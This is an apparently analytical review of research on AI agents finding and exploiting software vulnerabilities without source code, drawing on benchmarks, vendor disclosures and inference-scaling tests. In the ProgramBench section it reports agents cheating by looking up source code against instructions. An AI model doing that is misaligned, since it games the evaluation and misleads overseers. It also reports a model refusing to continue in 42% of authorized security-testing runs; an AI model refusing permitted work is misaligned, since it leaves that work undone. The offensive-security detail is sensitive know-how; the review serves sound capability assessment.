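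Knowledge of common designs is more useful to an attacker who also knows the common mistakes. Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) studied this for web applications written by language models. They suspected that a given model repeats the same mistakes, so an application's visible features would indicate its probable hidden flaws.

To test this, they had six models each generate a collection of applications. They scanned the source code with CodeQL and Semgrep and assigned each reported flaw to one of 59 actions that a user can see, such as logging in, uploading a file or paying. For each model, they then built a Feature-Security Table (FSTab), which ranks the flaws that most often accompany each action. In applications by Claude 4.5 Opus, for example, features that saved a new record often came with SQL injection, a flaw that lets a visitor's input change a command to the database. Checkout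 pages often lacked a limit on how fast someone could repeat a request.

An attacker would need source code only for the practice applications, which the attacker owns. Against a real target, the attacker would look up the visible features in the table and get a short list of suspected flaws. The list averaged about five CodeQL rules and eight Semgrep rules per application, each describing one type of flaw.

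The predictions also worked on kinds of application missing from the table. Kordonsky and colleagues left out one category at a time, such as online shops or blogs, and tested the table on that category. For the best-performing model, the table correctly predicted at least one flaw type in 86% of applications on average. Average coverage, the share of the flaw types found by the scanners that the table predicted, reached 85%.

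These numbers are less alarming than they look, because one correct suspect counts as a success and a generic list of a dozen common web flaws would also score some hits. The team took its correct answers from scanners, which can report flaws nobody can exploit, and did not try to break into the applications. The attacker also has to know or guess which model wrote the target. FSTab is best understood as a way to decide what to test first. That can still save a remote attacker many requests, and one table works against every application the same model wrote.

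### Programs that agents can run but not read

Measuring how well an agent has understood a closed commercial service is hard, because only the operator knows the right answers. Two benchmarks from 2026 avoid this problem by hiding the source code of open-source programs. The agent may run each program but not read its code, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026) did this with 200 programs, ranging from small command-line tools to the video software FFmpeg. The median program has 8,635 lines of code. The agents received the compiled program and its documentation, but file permissions kept them from opening the program in a decompiler. The paper calls the program a "comprehensive but opaque oracle" because it can show the correct behavior for any input, but agents see that behavior only for the inputs they try. Hidden tests, typically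 several hundred per program, then compared the agent's copy with the original.

An agent in this position has much freer access to the program than a remote attacker does. It has the program to itself, can run it as often as time allows, and can restart from a clean state at any point. Nobody logs or blocks its queries. But it has to reproduce everything the tests check, while an attacker may need to understand only one faulty request.

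None of the nine models that Yang and colleagues tested in May 2026 fully reproduced any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. But its runs cost only $3.81 per program on average, and GPT-5.4's cost 33 cents and ended after about 16 model calls, although the rules allowed 1,000 steps. These runs were short for the size of the task, so they are weak evidence of what an agent could learn if it kept going for longer.

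Yang and colleagues gave four of the models internet access and instructed them not to cheat. A panel of AI judges still flagged the three stronger ones for cheating on 20% to 36% of the programs, mostly for looking up the source code. The judges often disagreed, so the exact rates are uncertain.

#### MirrorCode

Epoch AI developed *MirrorCode* with METR, a research organization that tests what AI agents can do. *MirrorCode* gives models far more time and money, and its 25 target programs include Unix utilities, interpreters and cryptography tools. As in *ProgramBench*, the agent can run the program with any arguments and read the documentation, but can't see the source code or use the internet. The agent has to write a copy that produces exactly the same output as the original on every test.

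Unlike *ProgramBench* agents, MirrorCode agents also get example tests and a tool that scores their code against those tests while they work. A failed test shows an input on which the copy is wrong, so it serves as one of Angluin's counterexamples. To stop agents from simply memorizing the examples, Epoch AI hides an average of 34% of the tests. In the original study, each attempt at a small or medium program could use up to one billion tokens, with no time limit. The public leaderboard now covers only medium and large programs and allows ten billion tokens and seven days per attempt.

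The results were very different with budgets of this size. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports solve rates of 56% for Claude Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Even failed copies usually passed at least 90% of the tests. Epoch AI estimates the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. These results came out in mid-2026, and stronger models have appeared since.

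The best-documented case is gotree, a toolkit for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes that a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks without AI. The best copies passed all but one of the 2,001 tests, failing on an unusual case in a rarely used command for editing dates. That failure hardly matters to someone who wants a working copy, but it might matter to someone looking for vulnerabilities, because the original programmers also test rarely used commands less.

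According to passages from the study quoted in *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026), the agents made at least one perfect copy of 17 of the 25 programs, and a copy that passed over 99% of the tests for four more. They struggled most with ruff, a tool that checks Python code, and also had trouble with a mathematics package and a library that authenticates email. The Decoder reports that no model solved any of the largest programs, but a passage Clark quotes lists pkl, a configuration language with 61,000 lines of code, among the successes. The accounts probably differ because the study counted a nearly perfect copy of pkl as a successful rebuild, as it did with gotree.

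Opus 4.7 did much better on MirrorCode, where it could spend hundreds of dollars, than on *ProgramBench*, where it could spend four. The larger budget may not explain the whole difference, because the programs differ and MirrorCode's example tests gave agents feedback that *ProgramBench* agents didn't get. A larger budget also doesn't guarantee a solution. A single run on one of the largest tasks lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

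The models had probably also seen much of the source code during training, because the programs are public. Epoch AI screened for memorization and found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of remembering and failed on others they seemed to remember. That suggests memory wasn't the main cause of success, although Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped. An unfamiliar service would probably take more work to learn than gotree, judging by the compressor tests of Spence and colleagues.

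#### Paying for more questions

An agent with money left over can spend it on querying the program further, writing code or checking the result. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) compared these options on *ProgramBench* by varying which stage of the work a lead agent running GPT-5.6 Sol delegated to other agents.

Teams of agents did better than single agents but cost three to seven times as much. The extra money was best spent before coding began, on agents that explored the program's behavior by running it and helped plan the copy. Each additional $100 spent this way raised the score by 3.8 points, compared with at most 2.4 points for any other use. A team that delegated only exploration and planning scored as well as one that delegated everything, at half the cost.

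The explorers didn't have to be strong models either. When the lead delegated exploration to GPT-5.6 Luna, a much cheaper model, the team got almost half the improvement of an all-Sol team for about 14% of the added cost. When Luna wrote the code instead, the team did worse than Sol working alone. Adding more explorers kept raising the score, but adding more than four programmers or testers had little effect.

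Samway and colleagues also tried the Commit0 benchmark, in which agents rebuild Python libraries but start with the original file layout, an outline of every function and a set of tests. On Commit0, extra agents helped most with writing code. The comparison is rough because Commit0's smaller version has only 16 tasks and current models solve most of them. But the result fits the idea that agents on *ProgramBench* had to put so much effort into asking questions because they lacked the structure that even an outline of the source would provide.

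## What has AI found in real software without its source?

The tests above used programs with known answers, or at least a way to check each answer. Products on the market have neither, so nobody knows how many flaws they contain, and a reported flaw means little until someone confirms it. Most of the public evidence about AI and closed-source products comes from companies describing their own systems, so it matters who confirmed the results and what the AI could see of its target.

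### Grading the claims

Lbath and colleagues, who work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and two universities, devised scales for judging such claims. The scale for autonomy follows the industry's levels for self-driving cars, and rates a system by how much work it leaves to people:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing |
| A1 | Advises a person, who performs every action |
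| A2 | Carries out specific steps that a person sets |
| A3 | Plans and runs the whole task, but a person prepares each target or helps when the AI gets stuck |
| A4 | Completes the task on a given target without help |
| A5 | Also chooses its own targets, and works across many of them over long periods |

The review rates finding a flaw and proving it separately. A person who only checks the finished reports doesn't lower the level.

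The correctness scale, from C0 to C3, is based on the share of a system's reports that the software's maker or an independent reviewer confirms. At C0, most reports are wrong, and the result doesn't count toward any level of autonomy. At C1, most are right. At C2, they are right as often as a human expert's, which the review takes to be about 90% if nobody has published a rate. C3 requires the same accuracy on code that experts and fuzzers have already examined for years. The scale doesn't count missed flaws, so an agent that reported one real flaw and overlooked a hundred others would have perfect accuracy.

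We grade the evidence separately. E1 means the only source is the organization that built the system. E2 means the report includes details that others can check, such as named targets or published advisories. E3 means an independent party has confirmed the result.

The scales don't account for whether the AI had the target's source code. The review's "access" grade covers only who can use the AI system, from the lab that built it to anyone who downloads it. A system can therefore earn a very high grade for work done entirely on open-source software.

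That seems to be what happened with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released only to selected partners in April 2026. The review rates it A4 and C3 for both finding and proving flaws, with E3 evidence, because independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they assessed. Anthropic's public tally (2026), which covers this and other Claude models up to November 2, lists 5,087 vulnerabilities that the company had disclosed in 680 open-source projects. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by then and judged 94.2% valid. These numbers are impressive, and much better evidence than most companies offer, but they come from models that could read the source.

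### A flaw in decompiled factory software

The best-documented vulnerability AI has found in closed-source software is probably CVE-2025-5086, a flaw in DELMIA Apriso, which manufacturers use to run production. (CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalog of known vulnerabilities.) Jaiswal's *Pre-auth RCE in DELMIA Apriso* describes how an agent built by the security company Hacktron found the flaw.

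The product's server runs on .NET, a Microsoft platform whose compiled programs keep far more information than ordinary machine code. If the loyalty-points function had been written for .NET and shipped without obfuscation, a decompiler would recover the names `spend_points`, `balance` and `points`, and its output would look much like the original code without the comments. So although Hacktron's agent had the compiled programs and not their source, it was reading something close to source code. It also had the files from an installed copy of the product, including the settings that control which services run.

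People did much of the preparation. Jaiswal had audited the same product in an earlier job, and Hacktron tested its agent on code its researchers already knew because that made false alarms easier to spot. They decompiled the program for the agent and told it to look for unsafe deserialization that an attacker could reach without logging in. Deserialization turns received data back into objects the program can use. It is dangerous if the sender can choose what kind of object the program creates, because creating some kinds can run commands.

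The agent began by listing the places where the program deserializes data. One used a format that is safe unless a programmer changes a particular setting. The agent searched the whole codebase for that setting, didn't find it, and moved on. Later it came across a service that used a dangerous format and had no login check. A configuration file seemed to switch this service off, but the agent inferred from another file that the server would probably run it anyway. It reported the flaw, and the researchers confirmed that an attacker could run commands on the server with a single request, without logging in. According to Jaiswal, the agent found the flaw in ten minutes, after several audits had missed it.

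Others have confirmed the flaw. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2025-5086*, names "Hacktron AI" as the finder and rates the severity at 9 out of 10. It also shows that the US government added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on September 11, 2025, so attackers were using it by then.

The account of how the agent found it is still Hacktron's own. On the review's scale the discovery would be about A3, since people prepared the target, narrowed the search and proved the finding. It is a single success, reported without a failure rate. The agent's report was number 22 in the company's issue tracker, and Jaiswal doesn't say whether the other entries were also findings or how many of them were real.

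Two other results in the review probably belong in the same category, since companies usually distribute Android apps and firmware in compiled form. In August 2025 a system for testing Android apps became the first to earn the grades A4 and C2, with 97% of its reported zero-days confirmed. In November 2025 an agent for firmware earned a lower grade, with most but not nearly all of its findings confirmed. Android apps, like .NET programs, tend to decompile well unless their makers obfuscate them, so the 97% may be a poor guide to how an agent would do on a stripped binary.

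### Mythos Preview on closed software

Operating systems and browsers are harder targets, because most of their code is ordinary machine code and professionals have been searching it for decades. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes using Anthropic's model on such software. The model first turned a stripped binary into plausible source code. The researchers then gave it the reconstruction and the binary and asked it to find vulnerabilities, checking against the binary where appropriate.

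They then ran the same search as for open-source projects. The model rates every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. Separate agents examine one file each, starting with the highest rated, and a final agent reviews their reports and discards the unimportant ones. A reconstruction that divides the program into something like source files makes this search possible, which addresses one problem agents had in BinaryAudit, where they often decompiled functions almost at random.

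If a model's reconstruction of the source code omits a check that exists in the binary, an agent may report a flaw that isn't there. The agent can catch this error by comparing its finding with the binary. But if the reconstruction adds a check that the binary lacks, the agent can miss a real flaw, and it has no particular reason to consult the binary because the code looks safe. Repeating the search might not help unless the model also repeats the reconstruction.

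Carlini and colleagues write that the method found vulnerabilities, and produced exploits, in closed-source browsers and operating systems. They mention remote attacks that could take down servers, firmware flaws that gave them full control of a phone, and combinations of flaws that gave an ordinary desktop user administrator powers. They did all this work offline and followed the rules of each vendor's bug bounty program, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. They don't name the products because no vendor had released a fix at the time.

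That is a broad claim, and the article gives very little to judge it by. It mentions thousands of serious vulnerabilities but doesn't say how many were in closed products. It reports how many times the researchers ran the model on some open-source targets and what this cost, but for closed software it doesn't report how many programs they searched, how many flaws they found, the cost, or the rate of false alarms.

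The missing false-alarm rate is the most serious gap. On open-source code, the researchers relied heavily on AddressSanitizer, which checks for memory errors but normally has to be compiled into a program from its source. They say such tools "perfectly separate real bugs from hallucinations", but anyone working on a binary has to rely on slower or less complete checks. A working exploit proves that a flaw is real, but we can't assume that the model's other reports on binaries are as accurate as its reports on open-source code. By the review's standards, the April account of closed software is E1.

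#### The sealed findings

Anthropic did offer a way to hold it to some of its claims by including hashes of unpublished documents in the article. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. It is practically impossible to recover a file from its hash or to write a different file with the same hash. If Anthropic later publishes a document, anyone can compute its hash and check whether the company had that exact document in April. The hash doesn't show that the contents are any good, and the article itself points out that the file could be empty.

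Two of the hashes concern closed software, one for a bypass of a smartphone's lock screen and one for a remote attack that crashes an operating system. Anthropic promised to publish the underlying documents within 135 days of reporting each flaw to the vendor. For any flaw reported by April 7, when the article appeared, the deadline was no later than August 20.

On October 27, Anthropic published a report on five attacks that an unreleased research model had developed. Kumari summarizes them in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari*. Three provide little evidence about attacks on closed software, because Linux, most of Chrome, and the engine that Safari uses to display web pages are open source. The other two crashed Windows remotely and bypassed an Android phone's lock screen.

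These may well be the findings whose hashes Anthropic published in April. IT之家's *Claude AI 找漏洞实战* reports that Microsoft fixed the Windows flaw in April 2026, so Anthropic must have known about it around the time it published the hashes. But the April article credits its findings to Mythos Preview, while the October report credits an unnamed research model. Only the release of documents that produce the April hashes would settle whether the findings are the same.

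### Windows and Android in October

The Windows flaw let a remote attacker crash a server that uses HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's protocol. The attacker didn't need an account or have to trick anyone into clicking on anything. Mynavi News' *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026) explains that a few packets were enough to crash the server and that an attacker could keep it down by sending them repeatedly, but could not run commands or steal data. IT之家 gives the severity as 7.5 out of 10.

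This is much better evidence than the April account because the target is named, the flaw has a CVE number (CVE-2026-33096), and Microsoft fixed it. Mynavi News points out that Anthropic describes a bug in the Windows code for QUIC, the protocol that carries HTTP/3, while the public record lists the flaw under HTTP.sys, the component that handles web requests. The two work closely together, so this small discrepancy doesn't cast much doubt on the finding.

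An agent working on Windows also has an advantage it would lack with many other closed products, because Microsoft publishes files that name many Windows functions to help other companies' programmers debug their software. In tests by Spence and colleagues, weaker models in particular did much better when a binary still had its names.

As attacks on real products often do, the Android attack targeted some software with available source code and some without. Kumari reports that Claude combined weaknesses in Android's open-source components with others in Google Play services, which is proprietary. The model read the available code, reverse-engineered the rest and ran tests on a Pixel 9. Someone with a stolen, locked phone could have used the attack to extract photos and other personal data. The published summaries don't break down the work by component, so we can't tell how much harder the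 proprietary part was.

Anthropic says Google has dealt with the problem. But Mynavi News reports that the security site The Hacker News looked for a matching fix in public records and could not confirm one. Google may still have fixed the flaw, since companies can change their own services without announcing it. Without that confirmation, though, the Android result has weaker outside support than the Windows one.

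Outsiders don't know how many attempts failed in either case. The two published successes could be the only ones from a very large search, or a small selection from many. Clubic's *Claude a réussi à pirater Chrome, Safari et Android* describes months of work with a platform that ran many agents in parallel, and says the model had reverse-engineering tools for software without available source. Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* notes that the model isn't public and that the report shows no independent repetition of the tests. Microsoft's fix confirms that the Windows flaw existed, but not how much of the work the model did alone.

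### Live services

XBOW, a company that builds an autonomous hacking agent, has the best-known record on services that an attacker can only query. It entered the agent on HackerOne, a platform where organizations invite outsiders to report vulnerabilities. By June 2025 the agent had submitted 1,060 reports, according to Lbath and colleagues. The organizations had closed 886 of them and judged 72% of those, or about 640, to be genuine. The review rates this as the first A4 result for both finding and proving flaws, at C1.

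The organizations that ran the targets judged the reports, and they had no reason to favor XBOW. But XBOW compiled and published the total itself, so the evidence is E1. Its staff also reviewed the reports before sending them, so the 72% reflects the agent and its human reviewers together. The agent's unfiltered reports were probably wrong more often. Without the XBOW result, the first A4 system in the review would date to August 2025 instead of June.

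Only 130 of the 1,060 reports, or 12%, had led to a fix by then. Some of the others were probably too recent to have been fixed, and organizations don't fix every genuine flaw, particularly minor ones. Still, not every genuine report describes a way to break into something.

Most of the reports probably came from query-only access, because organizations on HackerOne usually invite people to attack their live websites without giving them the code. But some programs also cover open-source projects or products that testers can download. The review doesn't break down the 886 reports by what the agent had access to, so they can't all count as evidence for query-only attacks.

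The difference between XBOW's 72% and the 94% for Anthropic's open-source findings also can't safely be attributed to the missing source. The models are more than a year of progress apart, the targets and types of flaw differ, and an organization deciding whether to pay for a report may apply a different standard from a firm Anthropic hired to check whether a bug is real.

Some evidence suggests that newer systems do better on live targets. In October 2026 the company Tenzai announced that a model with downloadable weights had powered the top-ranked research operation in HackerOne's vulnerability disclosure programs. This is again a company's description of its own work, and a ranking depends on the number of reports a team sends as well as their quality. Independent investigators have also confirmed that AI agents under test found and exploited unknown flaws in outside organizations' live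 systems without anyone directing them to. The review rates this A5.

### Why the public record is thin

There are few confirmed cases partly because research on closed-source software often requires permission. Anyone can search an open-source project for flaws and publish the results. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers closed-source software only where the company is authorized to do the research. Probing a live service without permission is illegal in many countries. Criminals and intelligence agencies can ignore these limits, but they have good reason to keep their findings secret. The published cases are therefore a poor guide to how many flaws AI systems could find, or have found, without source code.

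Lbath and colleagues compared records in the public vulnerability catalog from January to October 2026 with those from the same months of 2025. The number that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8 times, while the number from third parties, such as researchers and bug bounty programs, rose 1.6 times. In the years before, third-party records had been growing faster. If AI helped outsiders as much as it helped the owners of the code, the two numbers should have grown at similar rates. The review suggests that the owners have gained the most from AI so far.

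This is weak evidence that source code still matters. A vendor often issues the record even when an outsider found the flaw, as Microsoft does for Windows. Many of the vendors and projects with the largest increases, such as the Linux kernel and Chrome, publish their code, so outsiders who could read it may have found many of the flaws. Only 2.4% to 2.8% of the 2026 records in each quarter list an AI system as the finder. The record for CVE-2025-5086, one of the more informative ones, lists the discovery only as "external", without describing what material the agent had when it found the flaw.

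## How much does success fall when the source is removed?

A better way to measure how much source code helps an attacker is to have the same agents attack the same program with and without the source. *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (David and Gervais, 2026) did this with 20 small network services, each containing one deliberate flaw. Ten were web services written in Python, and ten were "native" services, written in C and compiled to machine code, which accepted plain network connections.

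Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2) attacked every service in five arrangements, from a single agent to several cooperating agents. Each combination of model, arrangement and service ran once with source and once without, for 300 runs in each condition.

The agents could always send requests to a running copy of the software, but they could read the code only when given the source. David and Gervais call the condition without source "blackbox". In that condition, the agents could only send requests, even to the native services, because they did not receive the compiled program. A run succeeded if the agent named the right type of flaw and an automatic checker, which did not use a language model, confirmed that the exploit worked.

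Success fell from 67.0% to 32.7% when the source was missing. But the results for individual targets show that this average combines two very different cases:

| | With source | Without source |
|---|---|---|
| Web services | 132 of 150 runs (88.0%) | 91 of 150 runs (60.7%) |
| Native services | 69 of 150 runs (46.0%) | 7 of 150 runs (4.7%) |
| All services | 201 of 300 runs (67.0%) | 98 of 300 runs (32.7%) |

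Without source, the agents lost about a third of their successes on web services and nine tenths on native ones.

### Why the native services were so much harder

Much of the difference probably comes from feedback signals. The agents exploited an SQL injection flaw in one web service's login in all 15 runs with source and all 15 without. SQL injection is one of the best-known web flaws, so a model hardly needs the source to think of trying it. A successful attempt also has an obvious effect, such as logging the attacker in.

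One of the native services had a privileged password written into its code. The agents succeeded in 11 of 15 runs with source, because they could read the password, and never succeeded without source. As with the secret code for free loyalty points, a wrong guess reveals almost nothing about the right one.

A third service let a caller read memory beyond the end of a table, because it didn't check the requested position. Without the source, success fell from 15 of 15 runs to none. This drop is more surprising, because a single request with too large a number could expose the flaw. But the agent first has to find out that the service accepts a number, and in what form. Even then, the leaked bytes may look like ordinary data to someone who doesn't know what the table should contain.

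The gap between web and native services may also partly reflect how much the agents knew at the start. David and Gervais list a full address for each web service, such as one ending in `/api/login`, but only a port number for each native service. If the agents received these addresses, as the published prompts suggest, they knew where to send their requests on the web services and could often guess what the function did. On the native services, they had to work out the request format without that information.

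#### Four flaws that nobody proved

On four of the native services, no run succeeded even with source. Their flaws were a buffer overflow, a use of memory after the program had released it, a race between two operations, and predictable login tokens. With source, the agents named the right type of flaw in 49 of the 60 runs on these services, but the checker confirmed none of them. On the other 16 services, it confirmed every flaw the agents named correctly.

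This all-or-nothing pattern suggests a problem with the checker or the test setup. If these exploits had only been difficult, agents would probably have succeeded a few times, especially on the buffer overflow, which they identified in every run with source.

Without source, the agents mostly failed to find the flaw, so the checker doesn't account for the drop. With the four services left out, success on native code still falls by nine tenths, from 69 of 90 runs to 7 of 90. Agents with source identified the right type of flaw in 118 of 150 native runs. Without source they did so in only 7, and the checker confirmed all 7.

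### Three workers instead of one

The way the agents worked together mattered more when they had no source:

| Arrangement | With source | Without source |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 68.3% | 33.3% |
| Three independent workers | 75.0% | 53.3% |
| Three agents that vote on what to test | 66.7% | 25.0% |
| A planner whose top suspicion alone is tested | 53.3% | 20.0% |
| A planner plus a second line of attack | 71.7% | 31.7% |

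The three independent workers searched the same service without communicating, and the system kept the best result. This raised success over a single agent by 20 points without source (95% confidence interval: 8 to 33 points), but by only 6.7 points with source. The planner that committed to one suspicion did worst, probably because a first guess is less reliable without the code.

The contrast is partly due to a ceiling on success with source. The checker never accepted an exploit for four of the 20 services, so no arrangement with source got above 80%, and a single agent already reached 68.3%. The three workers had much more room to improve without source. Their result still shows that repeated attempts, which a larger budget allows, can recover some of the success lost when the source is removed. But on three services that agents often exploited with source, including the one with the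 built-in password, no run in any arrangement succeeded without it.

### How far the result carries

The services had only 15 to 44 lines of code, so an agent with source could read the whole program at once. Source would be harder to use in a product with millions of lines. But a tiny service also has few functions to discover, which makes query-only attacks easier than they would be on a real product. These biases have opposite effects on the measured drop in success, and the study gives no way to tell which is stronger.

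The agents also made little effort by current standards. All 600 runs cost $40.88, about seven cents each, and the average run lasted two and a half minutes of the 30 allowed. The models are several generations old, and newer ones running for hours might do much better without source. They might also do better with source, so the gap could shrink or grow.

Real web applications are harder for agents at either level of access. In *AXE*, Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used 40 critical flaws from such applications. Existing AI tools that could only query the application exploited 10% of them. A single agent with the source code exploited 17.5%, and AXE, a system that divides the work among specialized agents, exploited 30%.

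However, the agents with source also received the type of flaw and its approximate location in the code, as if a scanner had already reported it. That information alone could explain the difference between 10% and 17.5%, which is only three flaws. The comparison is therefore more useful as a check on the 88% success rate that agents with source had on the toy services than as a measure of how much source code helps.

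### When the attacker has the program

The near-total failure on native code applies to attackers who have neither the source nor the compiled program. The studies that come closest to testing binary-only access found a much smaller drop in success.

*MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five agents could attack 13 open-source Android apps, some with more than ten million downloads. The agents received an obfuscated copy of each app, either alone or with its source code. They acted either as a malicious app on the victim's phone or as a remote user with an ordinary account on the app's server. Each agent had two attempts at each task, with up to two hours per attempt.

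Zhang and colleagues judged the exploits using hidden checks they wrote for rules that each app must enforce. For example, the home-automation system Home Assistant can unlock the front door when the owner's phone arrives home, so only its own app should be able to report the phone's location. One agent found that the app accepted location reports from any other app on the phone, a previously unreported flaw.

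The agents broke at least one rule in 36 of 125 tasks (28.8%) without source and in 41 of 125 (32.8%) with it. That difference could be chance, since 11 of the 36 successes without source came in only one of the two attempts. Source seemed to help more with finding a variety of flaws. The agents found 17 distinct flaws with source and 12 without, including seven found only with source and two found only without.

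The results also differ between the two kinds of attacker. Acting as a malicious app, the agents succeeded in 26 of 65 tasks without source and 27 of 65 with it. Acting as a remote user, they succeeded in 10 of 60 without source and 14 of 60 with it. A difference of four tasks is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that a binary is a good substitute for source, because a malicious app attacks the program that the agents had, whereas a remote user mostly attacks the server.

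Zhang and colleagues warn that they didn't isolate the effect of source code. The runs with source also had unrestricted internet access and an app that wasn't obfuscated. Both should have helped, so the source itself may have contributed less than the small difference suggests. But the study may also understate the value of source code, because Android apps often decompile well and the models may have remembered code from these public projects. Claude Opus 5 scored 32% at both levels of access but refused to continue in 42% of its runs, so refusals rather than access may have limited its score.

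#### Memory flaws in stripped binaries

Machine code compiled from C or C++ is a harder test, and Zheng, Jana and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, included it. They collected 20 known flaws from ten open-source projects, all of which let a program read or write outside the memory it had set aside. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, searched for them with Opus 4.6:

| What the agent had | Flaws found, out of 20 |
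|---|---|
| Source code | 7 |
| Source code and general instructions for security review | 5 |
| Stripped binary, analysis tools and instructions for this type of flaw | 5 |

The agent did about as well from the binary as from the source. On seven programs where Zheng and colleagues checked every report, it also raised fewer false alarms from the binary (10) than from the source with instructions (77). But the instructions for the binary version were written for exactly the type of flaw in the test, which probably made up for some of the missing source.

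The binaries were also easier than most commercial ones, because Zheng and colleagues compiled them without optimization and chose only flaws they could still trace in the compiled program. With so few flaws found in any version, a difference of two doesn't mean much.

Claude Code's misses suggest that it often failed for reasons unrelated to source code access. In one program, an attacker could choose the length of a list. Claude Code read the source, found the right function, and concluded that the program always set aside enough memory for the list. It overlooked that the code multiplies the length by eight, because each entry takes eight bytes. For a very large length, this multiplication overflows and the program sets aside far too little memory.

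The researchers' own system, Veritas, found 18 of the 20 flaws from the stripped binaries. It uses conventional program analysis to trace how outside input reaches a risky memory operation. A language model then examines each path, and other agents run the program to test the suspected flaws. The researchers also designed the benchmark, and so far Veritas handles only this type of flaw. Even so, the result shows that better tools can more than make up for the loss of source code, at least on a narrow task.

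#### Taking away names and tools

Outside researchers usually can't test agents with the source code of software like Windows. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead varied how much help agents had in reading the binary. They asked agents to find as many flaws as possible in 12 parts of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. A flaw counted only if the agent's program crashed a fresh copy of Windows. A language model then judged whether the agent had explained the crash correctly and whether two reports described the same flaw, and people corrected some of its verdicts.

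Across all the experiments, agents found 146 distinct flaws that still crashed a version of Windows released nine months later. A crash is not a complete exploit, and some of these flaws probably do little harm. The crashes are still among the best evidence that agents can find unknown flaws in closed commercial software, because the researchers named the targets and repeated the crashes.

GPT-6 Sol found an average of 70 flaws across the 12 targets when it had Ghidra and the function names that Microsoft publishes. It found 44 without the names, and only 23 without Ghidra's decompiler and related tools, although it could still use a debugger. Kim and colleagues ran each reduced setup only once, so the exact size of each drop is uncertain. The 95% interval for the loss from removing the names runs from 4% to 54%.

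The 37% loss from missing names is larger than one might expect from the reverse-engineering tests of Spence and colleagues, where the strongest models lost little or nothing. One reason may be that finding flaws in a huge system depends on choosing where to look, which is harder without names. Without them, Sol read fewer functions and ran more experiments on each target, but only 1.4% of the experiments caused a crash, compared with 2.7% when it had the names.

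An agent may be able to do little with a binary if it lacks suitable tools. Lee, Kim and Zhang (2026) tested agents on other Windows software in *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries*. A system with specialized tools for exploring and debugging binaries produced confirmed crashes in 67.5% of cases, while the coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex produced none in their default form.

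#### An update as a substitute for source

When a company releases a security update, attackers can compare the old and new binaries to see what changed. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 known flaws in compiled, stripped open-source programs. Codex with GPT-5.6 received both versions of each program but no source. It triggered the intended flaw in 88% of cases and turned a flaw into a working attack on a test server in 20%.

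The team also ran Codex on 20 of the programs without the updated version. Codex triggered the flaw in 55% of cases, down from 90% with the update, and completed the attack in 10%, down from 25%. When it had both versions, the agent often found the flaw by comparing them, and it could check that an input crashed only the old one. An attacker who waits for an update may therefore need the source much less than one looking for a zero-day.

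Even without the update, Codex triggered the flaw in 11 of 20 real programs, while David and Gervais's agents exploited tiny native services in only 7 of 150 query-only runs. Access to the binary explains only part of this difference. Codex also used a newer model, spent about $37 per program instead of a few cents, and only had to trigger the flaw, which is easier than exploiting it. None of these studies gave the same agents all three levels of access to the same native programs, so it is still unclear how much of the gap comes from the binary.

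## Can a larger inference budget make up for missing source?

When David and Gervais took away the source code, their agents had half as many successes, but each run cost only about seven cents. An attacker without the source might do just as well as one who has it by letting the agent work longer or start over more often. The best measurements of how much a larger budget helps come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI gave models the same tasks with small and large budgets. None of its experiments removed source code, so they can't directly show how much budget would make up for not having it.

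### What each doubling buys

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which AISI and the security company Irregular let models work far longer than testers usually allow. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, AISI added a tool that condensed the model's earlier work so it could continue.

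Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Going from 25 to 50 million tokens therefore helped about as much as going from 1 to 2 million, although it used 25 times as many extra tokens. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones did. AISI warns that its samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to establish exact success rates.

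The same pattern held for longer attacks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on two simulated attacks, a 32-step attack on a company network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau, and required no particular skill from the person running the model. The best run on the company network still completed only 22 of the 32 steps.

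Why would the curve rise so steadily? AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that harder tasks simply contain more work. The institute took 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, and compared how long each would take a skilled person with the fewest tokens any model had used to solve it. The relationship was a power law:

tokens needed = *c* × (human time)<sup>*k*</sup>, with *k* between about 0.7 and 1.0

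A task that takes a person ten times as long needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens. A token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and each increase in the limit makes another group of tasks feasible.

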